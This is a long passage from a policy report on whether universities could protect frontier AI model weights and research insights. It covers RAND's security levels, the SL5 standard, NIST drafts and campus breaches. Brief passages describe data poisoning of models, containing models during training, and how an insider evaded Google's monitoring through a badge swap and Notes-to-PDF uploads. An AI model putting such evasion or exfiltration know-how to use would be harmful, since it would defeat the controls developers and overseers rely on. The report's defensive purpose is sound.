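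Tampering remains a problem before and after release. If someone slipped a hidden instruction into the training data or code, publication would spread it to everyone who used the model or built on it. Openness helps outsiders look for tampering, and the Apertus team added artificial text to its data so that researchers could study deliberate poisoning. But nobody can read 15 trillion tokens, and an attacker can use a published recipe to work out which public sources the next version is likely to use. The university would still have to control who could alter its data, its code and the files it offered for download.

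The university has to test the trained model before it can decide whether to publish, ideally with outside specialists and after each major stage of training. Developers can predict some results from small trial models, and the K2 team chose its mixture of data partly by forecasting scores at full size. But a forecast that a model will do well on coding tests is only loose evidence of how much damage it could do to a hospital's network. Until the tests are finished, the university has to protect the weights as if it will decide not to publish. It cannot add the protection afterwards, because it would not know whether somebody had already taken a copy.

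MBZUAI's release shows that a developer can publish in stages. At launch, MBZUAI had released only the final version of its largest model, and the intermediate versions, data and training code were still to come, according to its *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*. By November 2026 the university listed 380 saved versions and 21.6 terabytes of training data for the whole family. A more cautious university could publish its methods and test results first, then release the weights if the tests went well. Outsiders would get some of the scientific benefit early, but they could not check the results properly without the model, and the methods might help a rival build one.

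A university that built only models it could safely publish would need much less secrecy. It could stay some way behind the best open-weight models, as the Swiss have done, and still contribute a good deal to science. But it would not be hosting frontier development, where developers cannot be confident in advance that a new model will be safe to publish. A university's ability to protect a frontier model matters only if some models must stay secret for a time, either for the weeks that testing takes or for the years it might take defences to catch up.

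## What protection does a secret frontier model need?

RAND's five Security Levels match a model's defences to the attackers it is likely to face. RAND introduced the levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study that drew on interviews with 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. Its researchers listed the ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and worked out what it would take to stop them.

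### Attacks and attackers

RAND's list has 38 kinds of attack in nine groups. An attacker can:

- run malicious code on the developer's computers;
- steal or guess passwords and other credentials;
- break the system that checks who may have access;
- get around that system, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights;
- exploit flaws in AI software, or imitate the model by collecting its answers;
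- tap networks or pick up the faint signals that computers give off;
- enter the building or get hold of a device;
- tamper with something that a supplier provides;
- bribe, threaten or plant an employee.

Nearly all of these attacks have happened somewhere. Some are cheap to carry out. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker remote control of a computer. Defending well against one kind of attack does not make up for defending poorly against another, so a university with an excellent firewall could still have its model stolen through a bribed technician or a forgotten backup.

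The specialists then scored how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker, assuming a target with only basic security. Each Security Level is meant to stop one more class than the level below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Largest operation in that class |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
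| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million, with state support |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge |

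Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the state attackers in the last two rows. But the leading cyber powers can carry out operations of the SL4 kind more than 100 times a year, so a model could attract one without being a government's top priority.

### What each level adds

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL1 is ordinary good practice: regular software updates, a second check at login, basic staff training, and limits on who can open sensitive files. An organisation gets much of this by using modern equipment and a reputable cloud provider.

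At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers and tracks every copy. Guards control entry to the data centre, and outside reviewers test the defences. None of this deals with insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at this level.

SL3 is designed on the assumption that the attacker may already be inside. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights, and those people must use software that lets them use the model without copying the files. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. Security staff watch for unusual behaviour, search the premises for planted devices and set up decoys to catch intruders. The developer also needs two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the model.

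At SL4, the developer stops trusting software and ordinary hardware at the most critical points. The weights go into isolated storage, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields the weights from the rest of the machine even while the model is running. The security team needs experience with state hackers and enough authority to put security ahead of convenience. The developer occasionally tests employees' integrity and vets its investors. The weights now have four independent layers of security.

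SL5 doubles that to eight. The storage network has no connection to the outside world, nobody enters unsupervised, and protection matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security agencies. An SL5 system is defined only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of its attackers, whereas systems at the lower levels can "likely" stop theirs.

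RAND's specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed, sometimes completely, about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed judgements that are hard to test. The specialists also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some wanted no more than a few dozen, while others thought such a low limit was unnecessary and impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggests relying on restricted software like that in SL3, which could let a university's students and visiting researchers use the model without being able to take the weights.

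### How long would it take to steal the weights?

Weights have one natural defence, their large size. The time needed to send them out is their size divided by the connection speed. A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. A 100-gigabit line carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so a thief could send out the whole model in 80 seconds. If the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, the same theft takes 1,000 days.

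| Limit on outgoing data | Time to send one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 gigabytes a day | 10 days |
| 1 gigabyte a day | 1,000 days |

One gigabyte a day averages about 93 kilobits a second, not much faster than a dial-up modem. That is still more than 150 million words of text, which is plenty for a research group reading the model's answers.

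The theft would take 1,000 days if the thief used the entire allowance and nobody noticed. A thief who could use only a tenth of it without being noticed would need 27 years. One willing to accept a somewhat worse model could compress the weights to half a byte each and finish in 500 days. Either way, the security team would have a long time to notice, and the model would become outdated. If the computing used for frontier training kept growing fivefold a year, new models would use about 80 times as much after 1,000 days.

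RAND's specialists argued heatedly about such limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to normal work. Whether a limit is practical depends largely on how the host uses the model. Sending a billion people ten kilobytes of answers each per day would move ten terabytes out of the building daily, ten times the size of the model. A company therefore could not tightly cap the data leaving the copies that serve its customers, but a university that kept its model for research could set a tight cap. This is one of the few ways in which security would be easier for a university than for a company.

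A cap on outgoing data does not stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the building needs protection too. A cap is also weaker against a rival who collects the model's answers and trains an imitation on them. Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges. If each were four kilobytes long, they would total 52 gigabytes, which a cap of one gigabyte a day would let through in 52 days.

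The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. A ten-page description of a training method might be 30 kilobytes, which would get out in under three seconds. Even 50,000 lines of code, at 40 bytes a line, would take only about three minutes. Any limit tight enough to stop that would also stop researchers from getting results out, and it wouldn't stop someone who remembered the method.

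### Protecting what people know

For a July 2026 RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and added six attacks to the 38 they took from the earlier study, for a total of 44. Five of the additions are old-fashioned spying: watching or listening from outside the premises, doing so from inside, looking over someone's shoulder, drawing a researcher out in conversation, and getting information from former employees. The sixth is planting data that later causes an AI model to reveal what it has learned about the developer's methods. The specialists worried most about attacks through people. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, faulty settings and former employees, because these attacks depend more on the defender's carelessness than on the attacker's skill.

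The secrets are valuable because better methods save so much computing. The same study found that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights provide only one model. But the thief needs chips, data and engineers to use the method. Well-equipped companies and states therefore have the most to gain from buying or stealing one, and states are the hardest attackers to stop.

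Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. A developer must protect its weights first and then add the measures for insights. The two levels can differ, so a developer might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2.

The organising principle is compartmentalisation. The developer divides its knowledge into compartments and gives each person access only to the ones they need for their work, so that no single spy or stolen password reveals everything. ISL1 has no compartments, and any employee who can log in may be able to read any team's work. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it.

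ISL3 formalises this by giving each compartment a code name, a list of authorised people and its own non-disclosure agreement. Software monitors what passes between compartments. Staff label sensitive documents, clear their desks and may not use personal devices or removable drives for AI research. The employer screens recruits and uses software to look for unusual behaviour. Staff would notice these restrictions, but defence contractors and other security-conscious organisations already work in much the same way.

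ISL4 changes researchers' daily work much more. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls all of one compartment's servers cannot read another's data. Accessing the most sensitive insights takes two people, and systems that use those insights run on networks with no outside connection. Researchers work in soundproofed, radio-shielded rooms and cannot use AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. Their employer reviews their publications and social media, restricts their foreign travel and requires them to report certain relationships. They may work remotely only from approved fixed locations.

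At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Staff need a government clearance or an equivalent, cannot do the work remotely, and may have to live on site. Each compartment buys its equipment through separate channels, in case a state has compromised one supplier. Information passes between the most sensitive compartments only on physical media that several people have checked.

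Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how the data affects a colleague's secret training method. Without any precautions, the colleague pastes the whole method into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, the researcher asks a manager, and the other team provides a summary. At ISL3, an authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the method itself, and the monitoring system raises an alert because the two compartments have never exchanged anything. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer, and a hidden mark in the document identifies who received it. At ISL5, the researcher does not know who works on the method, and a security officer reviews the summary before it arrives on a removable drive.

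The strictest compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which AI research often depends on. The specialists disagreed about whether these measures were justified. Several from ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential against states. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that never became public, but they are also used to working for organisations that accept a great deal of inconvenience.

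### Building for the strongest attackers

RAND described SL5 without explaining how to build it. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that brings together people from AI companies, government and the data-centre industry, is trying to work out the details. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, covers only measures that take years to prepare. The task force wants AI companies to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to switch to it within six months of choosing to.

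The buildings would follow US government rules for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows, and shielding stops radio signals from revealing what the computers are doing. People leave phones and other wireless devices outside and enter through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two authorised people must be present at all times.

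The developer's network has no connection to the internet. Within it, the weights sit in smaller "weight enclaves", where only tested and digitally signed code can run. Each enclave has a hardware cap on outgoing data, like the one in the example above, in case every other defence fails unnoticed. Training has to happen inside an enclave, and so does research that examines the model's internal workings. Researchers cannot write and run code interactively there. That would be a serious nuisance for academics, who usually do this kind of research by making a small change, looking at the result and trying again.

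Each enclave must also be in a single facility, and anything too large for the cap has to be moved on encrypted disks. This might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, as universities would need to do if they pooled their computers over the internet.

Vetted hardware may take even longer to obtain than the building. The developer needs chips that can hide data from the rest of the computer, encrypt what they send each other and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Horizon uses, fall short because some of their protection depends on the computer's main processor. Buyers have to ask for better features during a chip's design, years before it goes on sale. A single university buys too few chips to have much influence, so it would probably have to wait for what large companies negotiate. The developer must also inspect equipment for counterfeits and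 tampering, and check its suppliers and their suppliers.

Closing some gaps may require government help. The draft has a five-tier system for vetting staff, but Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough against the strongest states. They suggest that developers may need classified contracts, access to government information or new legal powers. Government contractors can already get stronger encryption equipment than private firms, and may be able to use a federal programme of trusted chip suppliers. A managed national laboratory might therefore have an advantage over ordinary universities and AI companies in this area.

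Money and government help would not solve every security problem. The draft requires developers to quarantine and screen all outside data, in case someone has planted material to corrupt the model. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance connections between sites.

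### A federal standard for the computers

Universities may find a more modest federal document easier to use. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is a draft, numbered SP 800-239, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes many US technical standards. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers and looks for gaps in their security. NIST developed its existing security guidance for supercomputers with academic institutions and national laboratories, among others, so university computing staff would be starting from something familiar.

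The draft covers the computing environment, including the processors, the stored data, and the systems for using and managing them. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises the draft's recommendations. They are that operators should keep checking the identity of users and devices, give each only the access it needs, consider confidential computing, and require human approval for critical steps such as putting a model into use. In a data centre with several tenants, the operator, the tenants and the model owners share responsibility. A university with a tenant facility would need a contract that sets out each party's duties.

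Guo and Tomlinson's draft does not cover the site perimeter, the building, the systems that control power and cooling, the supply chain or the people who run the centre. NIST plans to deal with these separately. They account for much of the time and expense of reaching SL5, and a university that followed only this draft could end up with well-protected computers in an unsecured building. The draft is also voluntary, and the public could comment on it until 25 September 2026. Wiley Rein's lawyers think the final version may become a requirement in federal contracts, as earlier NIST standards have. A university that takes government money for AI computing may therefore eventually have to follow it.

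### How secure are the AI companies?

Outsiders can only estimate how well the companies meet these standards. Thiergart (2025) noted in *Security*, a talk given in May, that the companies' levels were not public, and estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have begun on SL4, and some were much further behind. Researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fail even SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, which suggests that they have improved, but two outside estimates are weak evidence.

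The companies are probably less advanced in protecting insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have the measures for ISL1 and ISL2 and could start on ISL3 now. Protecting insights is hard even for Google, which has a good reputation for security. Thiergart recounts that one of its engineers left with more than 500 documents about chip design.

The companies' statements in 2026 are less specific about security levels, but they acknowledge weaknesses. A host must now also contain the model itself during training. *OpenAI Says It's Cutting Off Internet Access For Frontier Model Training* (Campbell, 2026) reports OpenAI's October announcement that it would stop giving frontier models internet access while it trains them. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), the company cited the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure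 security. Cutting off the model is a step towards the isolation that SL5 requires, but a fully isolated network would also cut off staff computers. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the SL5 draft. Contributors did not necessarily endorse all of it, but its target of 2028 or 2029 implies that the companies have not reached SL5 yet.

On these estimates, a university would need about SL3 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights to be as secure as a typical frontier company is today. Matching the companies will get harder if they keep improving their security. A secure building takes years to plan and build, so a university that began now would have to match the companies' security at the end of the decade.

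## How well do universities protect their computers now?

Ordinary university computers are probably less secure than those of the leading AI companies, which outsiders place at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. A few newer university systems come closer to that level. Universities rarely publish tests of their defences, so most of the evidence comes from break-ins, lawsuits and engineers' accounts of the systems they built.

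### Why campuses are hard to defend

A company can choose its staff and give them computers it controls, but a university admits thousands of new students every year, who bring their own laptops and phones, and gives accounts to visitors and outside collaborators. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee has about 14,000 students and more than 6,000 staff. Greig (2026), in *Vanderbilt cybersecurity incident impacting campus devices and systems*, reports that when hackers attacked the university in November 2026, it asked everyone to shut down their devices and disconnect from the campus wifi.

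Departments also run their own computers. Shu and colleagues describe universities that have both a central cluster and "condominium" machines owned by individual professors. A professor who bought a machine with grant money will probably expect a say in how it runs, and the central security team may not know what is on it.

Universities are also slow to update research computers. *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) describes Balena, a supercomputer that the University of Bath ran for 400 users. Calculations could last a week, and administrators had to let them finish before installing new software. They therefore updated the machine about once a year, which gave attackers months to use newly public flaws.

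Some campus networks also let very large files bypass the usual defences, using a design called a Science DMZ. In network security, a DMZ or "demilitarised zone" is a part of the network for services that outsiders need to reach, such as a website. A Science DMZ serves this purpose for scientific data, so that institutions can send each other hundreds of terabytes, as Berkeley Lab's *ESnet’s Science DMZ Breaks Down Barriers, Speeds up Science* explains. An engineer at ESnet, the US Department of Energy's research network, coined the term in 2009, and Zurawski (2026) was still teaching the design to universities in January 2026.

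A Science DMZ lets a university transfer large files without passing them through a firewall, which can be too slow. A firewall inspects data packets as they enter or leave the campus, and during a huge transfer it may fail to keep up and drop some. The sending computer then slows down, which can cripple a transfer over a long distance. To avoid this, the university puts a computer used only for moving files close to the edge of the campus network, on a path with no firewall. A router there enforces fixed rules about which outside computers may connect. A separate system watches the traffic for signs of an intruder, and another computer keeps testing the line for lost packets. According to ESnet's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), firewalls typically add no protection beyond the router's rules in this setting.

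ESnet's *The Science DMZ Architecture and Security* argues that the design also improves security, because it separates different risks and keeps each part of the network simple. That argument is reasonable for data such as telescope images, which the owners want to share. But a network built for fast transfers is close to the opposite of what RAND and the SL5 Task Force recommend for model weights, which is a hardware cap on outgoing data. Over a fast research connection, a thief could probably copy a whole model before anyone read the intrusion alert. A university could keep a frontier model off such a network, but its researchers would lose the fast transfers they are used to.

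### What hackers have taken from universities

In March 2018, US prosecutors charged nine Iranians from the Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, with breaking into 144 American universities and 176 in other countries, allegedly in large part for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, they targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts between about 2013 and the end of 2017, got into roughly 8,000 of them, and copied at least 31.5 terabytes of data. In August 2026, prosecutors raised the number of defendants to 17 and the number of foreign universities to 178 (U.S. Department of Justice, *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign*, 2026), but the charges remain unproven.

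The stolen data would be enough for about 30 models of one terabyte each, but it came from 322 universities over several years, or around 100 gigabytes from each. The prosecutors' examples of the stolen material are journals, theses and electronic books, which thousands of people on each campus could already read. The often-repeated figure of $3.4 billion is what American universities had spent to obtain such material. Defense One's *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (2026) points out that prosecutors did not call the whole amount a loss.

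The case shows that hackers working for a state could keep getting into universities for years by tricking professors out of their passwords, but not that they could have stolen something the universities were guarding closely. The hackers also broke into at least 42 American companies and five government agencies. A state that badly wanted a frontier model would use better methods. But the same methods might be enough to steal algorithmic insights, because researchers discuss their ideas by email and the hackers had access to professors' email accounts.

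Hackers can also stay hidden for a long time. In 2015 Penn State's engineering college disclosed a years-long breach, according to Fortune (2015). That June, the US government's personnel office disclosed a data theft that may have been the largest in the government's history.

The intrusions of May 2020 are more relevant to a frontier host because the hackers broke into supercomputers. On 11 May the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, Britain's national research supercomputer, offline. According to the security company Duo, a Swiss centre and several German ones had trouble at about the same time, including the Leibniz centre in Bavaria, one of the largest in the world. INCIBE's *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020) counts nearly a dozen affected centres.

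The attackers used stolen SSH keys, files that let a researcher log in to a distant computer without typing a password. Davenport, who led Bath's response, says the attack spread so easily because heavy users of supercomputers collect accounts on as many machines as they can, and a researcher's folder on one machine may hold a key, a list of other machines and instructions for reaching them. Administrators also can't check whether a visitor from another university has protected the key with a password. Once inside Balena, the intruders gave themselves full administrator powers. They also appear to have brought a tool for altering the machine's logs.

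Bath received its first warning late on a Monday night, in an email with an uninformative subject line. By Wednesday afternoon the staff had concluded that the intruders had compromised the supercomputer itself, and they took it offline for nine days. Bath had no emergency plan for the supercomputer, its manager was on paternity leave, and a spam filter was catching the team's emails about the attack. Davenport still thinks the improvised team worked well. The wider response was worse. Edinburgh heard about the German intrusions through its computer supplier's British and German offices, not directly from the German centres.

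Nobody has publicly established who carried out the attack. Investigators found software for mining cryptocurrency on some of the machines, and Data Center Dynamics thought criminals were more likely than spies. Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage, and said in June 2026 that people without access to classified information still didn't know how the attack worked. The attack is therefore poor evidence about states in particular. But an intruder with administrator powers could have copied any unencrypted file on the machine, and Bath had no evidence either way about whether anyone had. Bath could tolerate that uncertainty because it kept sensitive data off the supercomputer. If the supercomputer had held a secret frontier model, the university would have had to assume that someone had stolen it.

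More recent hackers have mostly taken personal data:

| University | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | June 2025 | Systems failed, and a hacker stole data on about 860,000 people |
| Harvard | November 2025 | A phone scam gave hackers access to records of alumni, donors, students and staff |
| Pennsylvania | November 2025 | Hackers tricked their way into fundraising and alumni systems |
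| Dartmouth and Princeton | November 2025 | Both disclosed breaches within weeks of the other two |
| Copenhagen | October 2026 | An attack exposed data on 525,000 people, including national ID numbers |
| Texas at Arlington | October 2026 | Hackers stole personal information, and the Qilin gang claimed responsibility |
| Vanderbilt | November 2026 | An attack disrupted campus systems, and the BYOD gang claimed to have stolen data |

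SecurityWeek and Bloomberg's *Ivy League Hacks Pound Schools, Adding to Political Pressure* (2025) cover the American cases from 2025. A gang called ShinyHunters later published more than a million records each from Harvard and Pennsylvania, according to B2B News' *Hackers release stolen records from top universities* (2026). *Cyberattack on University of Copenhagen exposes data of 525,000 people* (Markovic, 2026) gives the Copenhagen figures, and *University of Texas at Arlington warns personal information stolen during cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) gives the Arlington details. Vanderbilt had not confirmed any theft when it began restoring its systems, according to *Vanderbilt restores systems after cyberattack as hackers claim data theft* (Arntz, 2026). BYOD had also recently attacked Michigan State and the University of New Mexico, where a hospital had to turn away ambulances.

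Ordinary criminals seem to have carried out most of these breaches, typically by fooling an employee in the November 2025 cases. A state could easily do the same. But databases of donors and students are easier targets than a training cluster, because many office staff need to use them every day. A breach of one is weak evidence of how well the same university could guard a separate building with its own network.

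A breach in the main campus systems could still endanger that building. If the secure computers accept the ordinary campus login, someone who takes over the login system may get into them too. Stolen personnel records would also help a spy decide whom to bribe or threaten. The public record probably understates thefts of research. Universities generally have to notify people whose personal data they lose, but they may not have to report it when someone copies an unpublished method, and they may never notice.

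### The rules for defence research

American universities already have to meet a common security standard for some of their unclassified work. The Defense Department often gives contractors information that is sensitive but not secret, such as technical details of equipment. Since 2017 its contracts have required them to protect this information under SP 800-171, a set of 110 requirements from NIST. These include limiting who can log in, keeping records of what users do, guarding against malicious software and writing a security plan for each system. For years the department mostly let contractors assess their own compliance.

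The department tries to check compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers basic precautions, Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and Level 3 adds measures against more capable attackers. The department began adding CMMC to new contracts on 10 November 2025, at first letting most contractors assess themselves. Under the schedule it adopted that year, contracts involving sensitive information would generally require Level 2 certification by an outside assessor from 10 November 2026. Level 3 would follow a year later, and the rules would apply fully from November 2028.

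Two lawsuits show why the department wanted outside checks. Both relied on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who mislead it. The law also lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds.

Penn State agreed in October 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle cybersecurity allegations involving 15 contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university left out required protections between 2018 and 2023. It told the Defense Department that some were missing, but allegedly gave false dates for adding them and then did not carry out its plans. It also allegedly used a cloud provider that did not meet the department's standards. The whistleblower was the former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research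 Laboratory. The university denied wrongdoing. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) suggests that the payment may have been lower because there was no known breach.

The accusations against Georgia Tech were more striking because they concerned a laboratory that did cyber-defence research for the military. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* alleges that the laboratory ran no antivirus software until December 2021 and had no security plan until at least February 2020. Georgia Tech also reported a campus-wide security score of 98 out of 110 to the Defense Department. Prosecutors said the score was false because the campus-wide computer system it described was "fictitious".

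The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* alleges that because "star researchers" brought in large contracts, the university gave in to them when they found the security rules troublesome. To satisfy the professor in charge, it allegedly approved the laboratory's refusal to install antivirus software. Two senior members of Georgia Tech's security compliance team brought the case. The university replied that the government "mischaracterized our commitment to cybersecurity" (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025). It settled in September 2025 without admitting liability, so no court tested the evidence.

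Two settlements can't show how common such failures are, and companies have faced similar accusations. But the incentive prosecutors describe exists at any research university, since professors who win large grants can take them elsewhere. At a university hosting frontier AI development, the leading AI researchers would have even more bargaining power, because companies would gladly hire them.

### Research enclaves and Isambard-AI

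Under the defence rules, SP 800-171 applies only to the systems that handle the sensitive information and those that protect them. A university can put these systems in an enclave, a separate network with its own accounts, computers and monitoring, and leave the rest of the university open. Researchers typically work in the enclave through a restricted remote connection and may need approval for any file they want to take out. Passing an outside CMMC assessment is much better evidence of the enclave's security than a score the university gave itself.

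Protecting a large AI cluster this way is harder than protecting documents. Cloud companies often keep customers apart by running each one's programs inside a simulated computer. Large training jobs usually run directly on the hardware because it is faster, which makes users harder to separate.

*Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024) describes how the University of Bristol planned the national supercomputer of that name, which it wanted to resist state-sponsored hackers and corporate spies. The plan was to house it in prefabricated modules in a car park on a science park at the edge of the city. The computer has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each include an H100-class GPU, so it has about half the computing power of Horizon in Texas. It cost more than £300 million, including five or six years of operation.

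*Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (Alam, Woods and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers get access to the Isambard supercomputer. The leader of an approved project invites a researcher, who logs in through their own university. Isambard's system confirms that the researcher belongs to the project and issues a certificate that expires after a short time. The researcher then connects to the supercomputer through a heavily restricted gateway. Access ends when the project ends or the leader removes the researcher. A stolen certificate would soon stop working, unlike many of the permanent keys that researchers relied on in 2020, which a thief could keep using for months.

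Isambard has protections that Bath lacked in 2020. Its 20 or so administrators have separate accounts that require a physical security key, and they reach the machine over their own private network. No single account controls the whole system. An outside company, NCC Group, monitors the system day and night. People outside the Isambard team can cut off a suspicious user, or all users, without waiting for the team to act.

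The British government has relied on the machine for AI safety work. Bristol had to design it to support what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute is outside the academic login network, so its staff need a separate login service that Bristol controls. This is encouraging evidence that a government and a university can share a large AI computer. But the system may handle only "Official" information, the lowest of Britain's three security classifications, so the arrangement doesn't show that Bristol could keep a company's or a government's most valuable model there.

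Alam and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. In late 2024 Isambard had not yet had an independent security assessment, and encryption did not yet cover the whole supercomputer, including its fast network and file storage. The login network connects thousands of organisations worldwide, and Isambard's operators have limited means of knowing how carefully each one checks its users. A hacker who took over a researcher's account at a poorly protected university might be able to log in as that researcher.

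The design also controls who gets in more than what they take out. It is meant to support open research, and Bristol wanted users to be able to move data easily to other national facilities and commercial clouds. Alam and colleagues describe no cap on outgoing data, so a researcher with permission to use a model's files could presumably copy them.

### How these systems compare with RAND's levels

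The following ratings are the author's judgement based on this evidence, not official assessments. They cover only model weights and exclude the classified systems that some universities run under stricter rules.

| System | Closest level | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary departmental computers | SL1 at best | Many personal devices and uneven management; some may lack even basic protections |
| Shared campus supercomputer | SL1 | Many users with accounts elsewhere, infrequent updates and little control over copying |
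| Enclave that fully meets SP 800-171 | SL2 | Good control of access and good records, but limited protection against insiders and strong states |
| Isambard-AI, as described in 2024 | SL2, with some features of SL3 | Separate zones, short-lived access and constant monitoring, but incomplete encryption and no clear barrier to an insider copying weights |

The ratings of the enclave and Isambard-AI are the least certain, because an enclave's rating depends on whether staff follow the rules every day, and Isambard-AI may have improved since 2024. Even so, a university that copied either design would probably be about one level behind a typical frontier company. Protection for algorithmic insights is likely to be weaker, perhaps ISL1, because researchers would still discuss their work over ordinary email and chat unless the university gave them other tools.

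A frontier host would need new computers anyway, so it would not have to repair its old ones. Bristol's team designed and installed its access system in less than six months, which it says was partly because it had few older systems to work around. A university can also pay for a better building or rent space in one, as the University of Texas did when it put Horizon in a commercial data centre. Getting professors to follow the rules may be harder. The head of security would need the power to stop a famous researcher's experiment, and the university's president would have to support that decision even if the researcher threatened to leave.

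## Could a university screen and restrict the people who work on the model?

A university could probably screen and restrict a small staff hired to work on the model. It would have much more trouble doing so with professors and doctoral students, whose careers depend on freedoms that a security officer would want to limit.

Organisations that guard valuable secrets usually have an insider-threat programme. They check backgrounds before hiring, limit access to what each person's work requires, and have a second person approve the riskiest actions. They also watch for unusual behaviour, ask about foreign travel and contacts, and withdraw access when someone leaves. AI companies already do some of this, and it sometimes fails.

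### How an engineer took Google's secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to write software that helps GPUs train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. He copied material from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have helped someone build a system that produces model weights, though they did not contain any weights themselves.

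Google had more security than most universities do. It had guards, cameras and door badges, and logged file transfers. It limited the most sensitive files to people who needed them, restricted network access from China, and compared where employees logged in with where they had used their badges. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding got around the badge comparison by having another employee scan his badge while Ding was in China.

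Google first detected an upload in December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. By then he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

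In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The theft convictions stood. The judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026).

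The August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. This is worrying because a trained spy would presumably have done better. Limits on copying and pasting, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their measures for ISL3, might have stopped the engineer. Google could at least use its logs to reconstruct what he had taken, but a university without such logs might never have found out.

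### The same controls on a campus

A full government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A scholar visiting for a semester could leave before it was finished. Doctoral students are easier to check, because American programmes usually begin with a year or two of courses, which leaves time for the check. But the university would have to admit them without knowing whether they could work on the project they came for. If the university did its own checks instead, it couldn't see intelligence files, so it could detect a false CV more easily than ties to a foreign intelligence service.

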